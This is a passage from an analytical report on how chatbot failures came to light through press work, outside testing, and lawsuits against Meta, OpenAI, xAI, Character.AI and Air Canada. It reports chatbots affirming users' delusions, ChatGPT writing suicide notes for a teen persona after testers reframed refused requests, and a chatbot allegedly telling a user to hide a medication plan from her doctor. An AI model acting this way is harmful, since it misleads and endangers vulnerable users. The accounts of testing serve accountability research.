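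Fast Company's first count was also far too low, as the magazine had warned it might be. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a collection more than twenty times as large, which a researcher had copied from the search results. It included what appeared to be confidential contracts, along with many requests for LinkedIn posts. OpenAI could ask search engines to drop the pages, but that would not delete copies others had already made.

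Unlike the other three investigations, this one needed no special access or expertise, since any user who knew what a shared link looked like could have run the search. Users did find a similar problem with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, in July 2026, when people on Reddit and X warned that Google was listing shared conversations and artifacts, which are documents and small apps made with Claude. About two days later, Axios' *Users' Claude creations are showing up in Google search* (2026) reported that searches still turned up artifacts, including business plans and a document on running a clinical trial, but not conversations. Anthropic said that it gives search engines no directory of chats, and that a link becomes searchable only after someone posts it where a search engine can see it. If so, removing a tick box does not solve the problem, because a friend who receives a link can expose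 the conversation by posting the link on a forum.

### Meta's chatbot rules, 2025

On 14 August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document, more than 200 pages long, defined which chatbot replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. The rules covered the company's Meta AI assistant and the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram.

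The document allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". A chatbot could tell a child that they were attractive, and one of the acceptable examples was an admiring remark to a shirtless eight-year-old, but the rules forbade describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Other sections let the chatbot write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and produce false stories about real people as long as it labelled the stories untrue. The document included a caveat that acceptable replies were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable".

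Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent questions in early August, the company removed the passages that permitted flirting and romantic role play with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and admitted that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Other passages that Reuters had flagged remained when the article appeared, and Meta declined to provide the updated document.

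According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, which is hard to reconcile with the word "erroneous". Perhaps none of them read the examples closely, but that would be a failure of the approval process rather than a drafting mistake.

The Wall Street Journal had already shown, in April 2025, that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual role play with users of any age. A company can respond to such a test by saying that the chatbot broke the rules or the testers pushed it. The document made that response much less convincing for romantic talk, because it showed that Meta's rules permitted such talk. But it does not show how many children had such conversations, which only Meta's logs could establish.

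Senator Josh Hawley soon opened an investigation and demanded documents. On 29 August, Meta said it was training its systems not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm or suicide with them, and that it would temporarily limit which AI characters teenagers could use (Singh, 2025, *Meta to add new AI safeguards after Reuters report*). Another spokesperson, Stephanie Otway, admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate (The Decoder, 2025).

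Senator Markey's office argued in a letter to Meta that the company had not revised the rules until Reuters made them public. Reuters' account is slightly different, with Meta deleting the worst passages after it received the questions but before the article came out. This still counts against Meta, because if the passages plainly contradicted its policies, it could have found and removed them without a reporter's help.

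Later evidence suggests that the company had heard objections well before then. In January 2026 a court in New Mexico made public internal messages that the state's attorney general had obtained for a lawsuit against Meta. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes them:

- In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic chatbots with under-18 personas was not "advisable or defensible". Meta's global safety head agreed that staff should push to block them.
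- In February a meeting summary recorded that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted the company to be "less restrictive than proposed".
- In March two employees discussed his rejection of parental controls and said that colleagues were working on romance chatbots that under-18s would be allowed to use.

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking" documents. He pointed out that the messages also show Zuckerberg wanting to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users and to stop adults from creating underage romantic characters. That is a fair reply to part of the accusation, but the position staff attributed to Zuckerberg dealt with explicit conversations, while the rules that Reuters published were about romantic ones. The filing also includes no messages that Zuckerberg wrote, so his views come second-hand. Some employees knew by March 2024, about 17 months before the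 public read the rules, that Meta was planning romance chatbots for minors. In January 2026 Meta removed teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had built a new version.

### Delusions in long conversations, 2025–26

One evening in April 2025, Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to a beach to meet someone called Aven, who never came. CBS News told her story in June 2026 in *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*, part of a report on ChatGPT users who had experienced delusions. CBS reported that such delusions can develop when a chatbot affirms or encourages grandiose, paranoid or imaginary ideas.

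People who believe what a chatbot tells them will rarely report it. Relatives may notice, but are likely to see a private illness rather than a product fault. During 2025, reporters at Futurism, the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal described users who had become delusional, paranoid or suicidal after long conversations with chatbots. Similar accounts from people who did not know each other made a shared cause easier to suspect. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Dupré, 2026) explains that the cases also had long conversations in common, and that users tended to disclose intimate details and treat the chatbot as a confidant or therapist.

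A collection of cases cannot show whether chatbots cause delusions, however large it is. ChatGPT was approaching 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Suppose one person in 5,000 develops a delusion each year for reasons unrelated to chatbots. That would be 140,000 people a year among 700 million users, and many of them would presumably discuss their beliefs with ChatGPT. Reporters could therefore find many cases even if ChatGPT had caused none of them, and could also miss thousands that it had caused.

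Transcripts are more informative than the number of cases. A full conversation can show whether the user or the chatbot first raised the false idea, and whether the chatbot questioned it or built on it. A chatbot that tells a frightened person that a false conspiracy theory is true has failed, even if the person would have believed it anyway. Showing that the reply caused the person's illness would require more evidence, such as a comparison of similar people who used the chatbot a lot and a little, or of users before and after a model change.

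Small's evening at the beach was in April 2025, the same month as OpenAI's flattering update. The update may not explain her delusion, because it was live only from 24 April to about the 29th, and a delusion that led her to expect a date might have taken longer to develop. Anyone with the dated logs of her conversations could check which version of the model she was using. OpenAI did not publish its accounts of the update in response to any of the reported cases.

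By 2026 researchers were also reviewing the problem. Dupré's October article covers a paper in the journal *JMIR Mental Health* by a team at Northeastern University London and King's College London. The team reviewed existing research and linked emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worse mental health symptoms and self-harm, while acknowledging possible benefits such as a short-term reduction in loneliness. The article's headline, which says that chatbots "Appear to Be Causing Serious Psychological Harms", goes further than those findings. The paper adds academic support for taking the reports seriously, but a review cannot establish causation if the underlying studies have not.

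### Sources and selection

Press investigations depend on what reporters can obtain. Anyone could question New York's chatbot, but Horwitz needed a copy of Meta's rules, and the Wall Street Journal needed inside knowledge to describe the staff debate over the Tumbler Ridge account. Reporters also have to gain access again each time. After Meta refused to release its revised rules, an outline of them became public only because another outlet, Business Insider, obtained guidelines for the company's contractors, according to Engadget's *Meta has introduced revised guardrails for its AI chatbots*. The people who supply documents decide which ones to pass on, so a reporter may see the most damaging page without seeing the reply to it.

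The most shocking detail can also draw attention away from the others. Reuters reported on Meta's rules for racist arguments, false medical information and violent images, as well as for conversations with children. The safeguards Meta announced two weeks later were all for teenagers. It was reasonable to prioritize them, but the coverage gave the company much less reason to explain its other rules.

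All four investigations came from American newsrooms writing in English. The Markup did more than most to compensate, publishing jointly with Documented, which covers New York's immigrant communities, and finding similar errors when it asked questions in other languages. The city's auditors later noticed that the chatbot's answers could change with word order, or when "nyc" replaced "NYC", and warned that people who speak English as a second language might fare worse. Speakers of other languages may be more likely to encounter a fault and less likely to reach a reporter who will investigate it. Distance from American newsrooms could also help explain why nobody picked up the early complaint about Bing that Deepa Gupta made from India. The bias can carry over into catalogues built from news. The OECD's *OpenAI Removes ChatGPT Sharing Feature After Private Conversations Indexed by Google* (2025),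 for example, is dated to Fast Company's article, not to when the first conversation became searchable.

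## Failures found by outside researchers' tests

Researchers outside the companies documented three of the seventeen failures by systematically counting bad responses: ChatGPT's dangerous advice to supposed 13-year-olds, AI assistants' misreporting of news, and Grok's sexualised images. A similar October 2026 test of ChatGPT for Teens is not one of the seventeen but offers a recent comparison. Users and reporters can show that a chatbot gave a bad answer, while a systematic test can also show how often it does so, at least for the questions tested.

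### How an outside test works

Researchers first decide whether to ask questions as themselves or to invent a persona, such as a lonely teenager, and register an account with a matching age. They write the prompts in advance so that every chatbot gets the same ones, and they often send each prompt many times because the answers vary. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes putting the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and reports a handful of clear inconsistencies. Finally, people or another AI model score each response against written criteria.

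Outside researchers measure the share of a chatbot's responses that fail. If 50 of 1,000 responses fail, the failure rate is 5%, and others can check it by sending the same prompts. A screenshot can't establish a rate because, like the Michigan student's exchange with Gemini, it shows one failure among an unknown number of conversations. A test's failure rate applies only to the prompts used, so a result for questions about self-harm doesn't show how the chatbot handles homework.

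### ChatGPT and 13-year-old personas, August 2025

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) describes a test in two parts. In the first, staff opened three ChatGPT accounts with a registered age of 13. "Bridget" was depressed, "Sophie" was fixated on losing weight, and "Brad" wanted to impress his friends with alcohol and drugs. Staff had up to two hours to send each persona's 20 prompts. When ChatGPT refused, they said the request was for a friend or a presentation, and they sometimes accepted its offers to continue. Within two minutes, ChatGPT gave Brad a plan for getting drunk, and after 72 minutes it wrote suicide notes for Bridget. According to PBS, Associated Press reporters reviewed more than three hours of these conversations and saw that ChatGPT typically warned against risky behaviour but then supplied detailed, personalised plans.

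In the second part, the researchers sent each of the 60 prompts 20 times through OpenAI's API, the interface that software developers use, and labelled the 1,200 responses by hand. A second researcher checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. They judged 638 responses harmful, or 53%, which became the widely quoted figure. The rate was 66% for eating disorders, 50% for drugs and alcohol, and 44% for suicide and self-harm.

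The API tests did not use the teenage accounts, so the 53% mostly describes how the model answered someone of unknown age. In the recorded conversations with those accounts, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer, compared with 36 that did so at least once in 20 attempts through the API. The difference may be partly because the staff could argue with a refusal in conversation.

The other 24 prompts never produced a harmful answer through the API, so all 638 harmful responses were among the 720 responses to the remaining 36 prompts, a rate of 89%. ChatGPT was fairly consistent about which questions it answered badly, so a different list of questions could have given a much higher or lower overall figure for the same model.

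The researchers counted a response as harmful if it could lead to injury or unsafe behaviour, even if it included a warning. Their list includes a request for a 500-calorie-a-day diet, which no service should give a 13-year-old, and a question about whether skin-picking slows healing, which a school nurse might well answer. They published the whole list, so readers can judge it.

OpenAI's published rules already barred its models from encouraging or enabling self-harm. In July 2025, Altman had said that the company was studying young people's "emotional overreliance" on ChatGPT. His statement shows that the company was generally aware of risks to teenagers, but not that it knew how often its model gave answers like these. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, but the test may not have been the reason, because parents had already sued the company over their son's death.

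### Answers about the news, October 2025

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested chatbots with ordinary questions. They took 30 from searches that audiences had made, such as who the Pope is and how Donald Trump calculated his tariffs. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put these questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

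The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, at 31%, usually because the cited source did not support the claim or the answer had no source. Inaccuracies that could materially mislead a reader appeared in 20%. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, the chatbot presented a satirical radio sketch as fact and linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information.

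Gemini raised the average, with significant problems in 76% of its answers compared with 30% to 37% for the others. Without it, the overall figure would have been about 34%. The rate also varied with the type of question. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47% of answers about the Myanmar earthquake's death toll, which had kept changing.

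The questions were realistic, but each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. Journalists could therefore check how the assistants treated reporting they knew well, but the instruction may also have affected the sourcing results. The EBU noted that the assistants still drew on other publishers, and the journalists did not mark them down for it.

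The BBC had run a similar study a few months earlier. The share of answers to the BBC's questions that had significant problems fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the later one, an improvement that no single bad answer could have shown. The EBU also asked AI developers to publish their own results regularly by language and market, which would show whether the developers already knew about these errors.

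### Grok's sexualised images, December 2025 and January 2026

On 29 December 2025, xAI launched a feature that let people on X alter photographs by typing a request to Grok. AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026) gives "put her in a bikini" as an example of such a request. Grok posted the results publicly, as it had posted its text answers earlier in the year, so anyone could see them, including the people pictured. Victims complained and reporters covered the story within days.

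Researchers began counting Grok's sexualised images almost immediately. Copyleaks, which makes AI-detection software, identified about one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute among those it monitored on 31 December, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) examined about 20,000 images from the week around New Year and found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing.

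France, the UK, India, Australia, Malaysia and Brazil were among the countries that began investigating (TechSpot, 2026), and several countries banned Grok. X at first put the responsibility on users, warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 9 January, it limited image generation to paying users. On 14 January, it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month*. This change amounted to an admission that the feature was at fault as well as its users.

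The best-known estimate came out on 22 January, so it cannot have prompted those changes. The Center for Countering Digital Hate arrived at it in four steps, using figures set out in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*:

1. It put the total number of images that Grok made on X from 29 December to 8 January at about 4.6 million.
2. It took a random sample of 20,000.
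3. It classified them with the help of AI. This gave 12,995 sexualised images, or 65%, of which 101 appeared to show children.
4. It scaled the sample up. Each sampled image stood for about 231 in the total, which gave roughly 3 million sexualised images, including 23,338 of children.

With a random sample of this size, the first figure's margin of error is small, at about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images. The figure for children is much less certain because it rests on only 101 images, and a reasonable range would be about 19,000 to 28,000. Neither range allows for errors in the total or the classification. The classifier may have mislabelled images as sexual or non-sexual, or labelled young-looking adults as children.

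The New York Times (2026) made a separate estimate. It ran 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one that looked for women and one that looked for sexual content, and staff checked a selection by hand. The three counts differ in what they measured:

| Researchers | Images examined | Images made | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | About 20,000 | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
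| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or about 3 million in 11 days |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 1.8 million in nine days |

The last two estimates are closer when expressed as daily rates, at about 270,000 and 200,000 images a day, and the newspaper counted only images of women. Two teams using different methods both found millions of sexualised images, which makes that scale credible even if the exact figures are not.

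The 3 million figure is a count of images, not victims. The researchers did not look at the original photographs or the prompts, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some people may have been altering pictures of themselves. But the estimate leaves out images made in Grok's separate app. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove sexual images of children, said people had also used that app to create such images.

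The sample also showed that 29 of the 101 images of children were still publicly available in posts on X on 15 January. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that a picture could remain accessible at its own web address even after X removed the post. xAI had the requests and the images, so it did not need to estimate any of this.

### ChatGPT for Teens, October 2026

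OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT with extra protections for 13- to 17-year-olds on 18 August 2026. Common Sense Media, an American advocacy group, had already been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts that summer, and its Youth AI Safety Institute repeated the same prompts after the launch to see what had changed. The institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) covers more than 4,000 prompts in all and rates the product an "unacceptable risk".

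ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. That is a better result than the one from August 2025, although the two tests used different prompts and scoring. The institute's main concern was whether ChatGPT directed teenagers to help. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the mental health prompts called for a crisis hotline, a professional or another medical resource. ChatGPT offered at least one of these for 77% of those prompts before the launch and 74% after it, a difference of about six prompts that could be ordinary variation between runs. The drop in hotline referrals, from 33% to 23%, is harder to attribute to such variation. But recommendations to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The model may have changed between the two rounds, so the new teen settings did not necessarily cause any of these shifts.

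OpenAI disputed the findings on several points, which Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, set out:

- **Alerts to parents.** Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts, for up to an hour each, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI replied that many of the accounts had not finished linking to a parent's, which can take several hours. The institute found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for more, but did not say how many. If any had been linked for more than three hours when the conversations began, OpenAI's explanation does not cover them.
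- **Age prediction.** Testers spent seven days on accounts registered to 19-year-olds, said they were 13, and were never moved to the teen version. OpenAI said that its system can take up to two weeks and that users have some added protection meanwhile. The test was therefore too short to show that the system fails, but it does show that a child who lies about their age can go a week without the full protections.
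- **Crisis referrals.** OpenAI said its larger-scale data showed that ChatGPT was displaying more hotline information to under-18s. Both sides could be right. ChatGPT gave crisis resources in response to 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that the experts thought did not need them, so a higher total need not mean that more teenagers in crisis saw a hotline.
- **Study Hours.** Parents can set times when new chats begin in a tutoring mode, but teenagers can leave it by deleting a short prefix. OpenAI said this was intentional.

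OpenAI explained the linking delay when the institute showed it a draft before publication, and then added the delay to its help pages. Until then, a parent who linked the accounts during a crisis would have had no reason to expect a wait of several hours.

### Prompts, scorers and updates

Companies often object that testers' prompts are unrealistic. The objection is reasonable when a test claims to show what typical users experience, because showing that requires studies of real usage logs. It is much weaker when the test is meant to check a safeguard. Parental alerts, for example, exist for the few teenagers who will tell ChatGPT that they are planning suicide, so a test of the alerts has to include such messages.

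More seriously, the organisations doing the scoring often have a stake in the result. The Center for Countering Digital Hate campaigns for regulation, and public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media receives money from OpenAI and other companies whose products it rates, which gives it a conflict in the opposite direction.

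Good design can limit the bias. The EBU hid the assistants' names from its journalists, and the institute's psychiatrists decided which prompts needed a referral before anyone saw the answers. The EBU's teams also rechecked every significant problem a journalist reported, which would catch false alarms but not errors the journalist had missed. The institute did not calculate how often its scorers agreed. Publishing every response with its score would let critics rescore the answers.

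Results also go out of date. The EBU's journalists tested ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-4o, but by the time their study appeared in October 2025, OpenAI had moved free users to GPT-5. The figures are still good evidence of what the company gave the public that spring, but anyone choosing a chatbot now needs a new test. The BBC's second round and the institute's before-and-after comparison show how researchers can repeat a test to track changes in chatbots.

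### Permission to test

Companies can also make testing difficult. Oliver Marsh, head of tech research at the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, wrote that X had blocked the group's research into sexualised images on the platform (Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*). Terms of service are another obstacle. OpenAI's rules prohibit using ChatGPT to promote suicide or self-harm and allow the company to act against accounts that break them. The researchers behind the fake teenagers asked for such material. They cited OpenAI's lack of action against their accounts as evidence of weak enforcement, but stricter enforcement could have ended their test.

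Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues proposed a way round this in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). They wanted AI companies to borrow from software security, where many firms invite outsiders to report flaws and some pay rewards for them. They proposed three changes:

- Researchers would submit flaw reports in a standard format, with enough detail for a company to reproduce the problem, and would follow agreed rules of conduct.
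- Companies would accept reports about a broad range of flaws, not just security holes, and would give legal protection, known as a safe harbour, to researchers who act in good faith.
- A shared system would pass each report to everyone it might affect, because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards may also work on another's.

The safe harbour deals most directly with terms of service. Under it, a company would promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules, and the promise could also cover account bans. A standard report would help with disputes like the one over parental alerts, because it could record when each account was linked and each conversation took place. The shared system would suit the EBU's findings, which involved four companies at once.

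The proposal's reporting channel would be of little use if nobody answered the reports, and companies might interpret "good faith" narrowly when the findings are embarrassing. No company can waive the criminal law, so a safe harbour would not let researchers test Grok by asking for sexual images of children. To find failures of that kind, researchers would still have to sample material that other people had already made, which requires access to the platform's data.

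## Failures that surfaced through courts and regulators

Lawsuits can make public the conversations real users had with a chatbot and the messages employees sent about them, neither of which outside testers can read. Three of the seventeen failures became public mainly through legal action: wrong advice from Air Canada's chatbot, and the deaths of two teenagers whose parents sued Character.AI and OpenAI, respectively. Only the Air Canada case has ended in a ruling on the facts, so the central claims in the other two are still allegations.

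### How private evidence becomes public

An American civil lawsuit begins with a complaint, a usually public document in which the person suing sets out what happened and why the defendant is liable. In chatbot cases, it often quotes conversations that a family recovered from a phone, computer or account, so words that only the user and the company had on record can become public on the day of filing. The family's lawyers choose the quotations, and no court has checked them at that stage. In Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* against OpenAI, Adam Raine's parents vouch from personal knowledge only for what they themselves did and experienced. They allege everything else "upon information and belief", meaning they believe it but have no first-hand knowledge of it.

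When a defendant asks the judge to dismiss a case, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers whether they would amount to a legal wrong. A ruling that lets the case continue is therefore not a finding that the events happened.

In the next stage, discovery, each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. This is the best chance of learning what a company knew, but the records go to the opposing lawyers first, often under a confidentiality order. The public sees them only if someone files them in court and the judge does not keep them sealed. Meta's internal messages about romantic chatbots became public this way in January 2026, after New Mexico's attorney general obtained them.

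### Air Canada, 2022–24

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it answered that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, bought two full-price tickets and applied for a partial refund on 17 November.

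After weeks of emails, Moffatt sent the airline a screenshot of the answer on 5 February 2023. On 8 February, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. The airline therefore knew about the failure by then at the latest, but it still did not pay the refund.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's small claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, dated 14 February 2024, tribunal member Christopher Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot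 was part of the airline's own website. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

The legal press reported the ruling within two days, for example in Khan (2024), *Court rejects Air Canada’s ‘remarkable’ denial of liability*. That was 15 months after the chatbot gave its answer and just over a year after the airline admitted the error to Moffatt.

Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers drew an adverse inference, assuming that any such evidence would not have helped the airline, and accepted Moffatt's figure. Adverse inferences give companies a reason to produce their records, but only on points that affect the claim. The ruling does not cover how many other customers had received the same advice, because that number made no difference to Moffatt's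 refund.

The airline had also offered Moffatt a $200 goodwill coupon. If he had taken it and given up, the public might never have heard about the chatbot's mistake.

### Character.AI, 2024–26

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024, according to the ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. That October, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in a Florida federal court. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them. She alleged that a Character.AI chatbot had drawn her son into sexualised conversations and prompted him to take his own life.

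The company argued that the First Amendment covered what its chatbot wrote. The judge rejected this and let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The ruling mattered to other families because a broad free-speech defence could have ended many such cases before discovery. It did not decide whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

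No court will now decide that question unless somebody reopens the case. Garcia settled with all the defendants, according to a filing of 7 January 2026, and they also settled four other cases (Duffy, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*). The agreement was only "in principle" (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms or ask to reopen it (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*). Miller contrasted the settlement with the response of the social media companies, which were fighting similar claims in court (2026, *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*).

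Garcia's decision to settle is understandable, since a trial would have been slow and uncertain, and strangers would have argued over her son's private messages. But the settlement also meant that no jury would hear evidence about what Character.AI knew of his conversations, or when it knew.

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets an American company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself under court supervision. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if no suitable buyer came forward.

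Character.AI's court filings confirm that legal trouble contributed to its bankruptcy, but they don't show how much. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company cited its high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the debt at more than $50 million and emphasises the cost of development.

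These disclosures cover the company's finances and reveal little about the safety of its chatbots. Bankruptcy may make safety harder to investigate, because it generally pauses lawsuits against the company. People with claims must also compete with other creditors for whatever money is left. Disney has agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. That is less than half of the reported debt.

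### ChatGPT and Adam Raine, 2025–26

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents searched his devices and found months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had started using regularly for schoolwork the previous September. They sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August, and their lawyers wrote that OpenAI's role "would have remained hidden forever" without the search.

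The Raines allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In October they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in the months before his death (Ostrovsky, 2025). They cite two changes to the company's rules for its models. In May 2024, OpenAI allegedly replaced an outright refusal to discuss self-harm with an instruction to stay in the conversation and make the user feel heard. In February 2025, it allegedly took suicide and self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care" instead. There is a reasonable argument for the first change, since a flat refusal could leave a distressed person feeling more alone. The family argues that the new rules also kept ChatGPT talking when it should have stopped.

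The most important allegations about what OpenAI knew concern its monitoring software. Edelson PC wrote that the software flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with a confidence score above 50% and 23 with a score above 90%. The firm said weekly flags rose from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April 2025.

If these figures are right, OpenAI's software had detected a worsening pattern, but that does not mean any employee knew about it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, staff discussed the account and the company banned it. By the lawyers' own account, the software also missed things, scoring the last picture Raine uploaded at 0% for self-harm risk.

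It is also unclear when the software produced the scores. The lawyers say it did so in real time, but they refer to OpenAI's Moderation API, a tool that outside developers can run on any text. Somebody could have run the recovered conversations through it after Raine's death. Scores produced that way would show what OpenAI was able to detect, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did detect. The company's logs should show when the scoring took place.

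In the complaint, the lawyers also counted 213 mentions of suicide by Raine and 1,275 by ChatGPT, about six times as many. The count does not separate harmful replies from helpful ones, because a reply that urges somebody to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

OpenAI answered in court on 25 November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. Kang (2025), in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*, reported that OpenAI also argued the boy's misuse of the service was responsible.

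The two accounts of the conversations could both be true, because a chatbot can recommend help more than 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. Readers would need the full transcript to judge how it usually responded, but OpenAI filed it under seal, according to *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* on the news aggregator Particle.news.

### What OpenAI said about long conversations

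On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post called "Helping people when they need it most". The company wrote that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training degraded. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that went against those safeguards.

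OpenAI said it had learned this "over time", so it knew about the weakness before 26 August. The Raines' lawyers treat the post as an admission that OpenAI had been hiding a dangerous flaw. But the post does not include a date for the discovery, and without one there is no way to calculate the disclosure lag or tell whether the company knew while Raine was alive.

The complaint itself includes evidence that OpenAI had published relevant test results slightly earlier. On 7 August, 19 days before the suit, the company released a technical report on its GPT-5 model that included new results for GPT-4o, the model Raine had used. The lawyers compare two of GPT-4o's scores for handling requests for self-harm instructions, which were 100% on single prompts and 73.5% in conversations with several turns. The second test may have been harder in other ways, so the length of the conversations may not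 explain the whole drop. A specialist could still have found the weakness in the report before the lawsuit, but a parent would have been very unlikely to.

### Where the case stands

In February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' case with 11 others for joint management, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) paused all 12 cases until the court system assigned them a trial judge. In the meantime, neither side could file motions to force the other to hand over evidence, though they still had to try to resolve existing evidence disputes between themselves. Joint management should eventually save families from fighting separately for the same documents, but the Raines, who had sued first, had to wait for the others.

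The group had grown to about two dozen suits by July, when lawyers told the court it could soon pass 50, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). By 1 December there were 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI's legal responsibility was still unresolved almost 20 months after Raine's death.

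### A death after stopping medication, 2026

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle who had epilepsy, died around 12 February 2026. The official cause was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. Her parents sued OpenAI on 27 October, alleging that ChatGPT had drawn up a schedule for her to stop her seizure medication and told her not to mention the plan to her doctor. When she reported worrying symptoms, it allegedly reassured her that they were only withdrawal. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reported the family's claim that the chatbot was in effect practising medicine without a licence.

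Wan and ChatGPT had exchanged more than 270,000 messages since early 2023. Cara (2026) reports in *A Woman Asked ChatGPT How to Get Off Her Seizure Meds* that the family gave New York Times reporters all of her transcripts. Reading them at ten seconds a message would take 750 hours, so any complaint or article can quote only a tiny part. Independent access therefore matters, because reporters with the full record can look for passages that a family's lawyers left out. Cara notes that ChatGPT did sometimes advise Wan to talk to her doctor.

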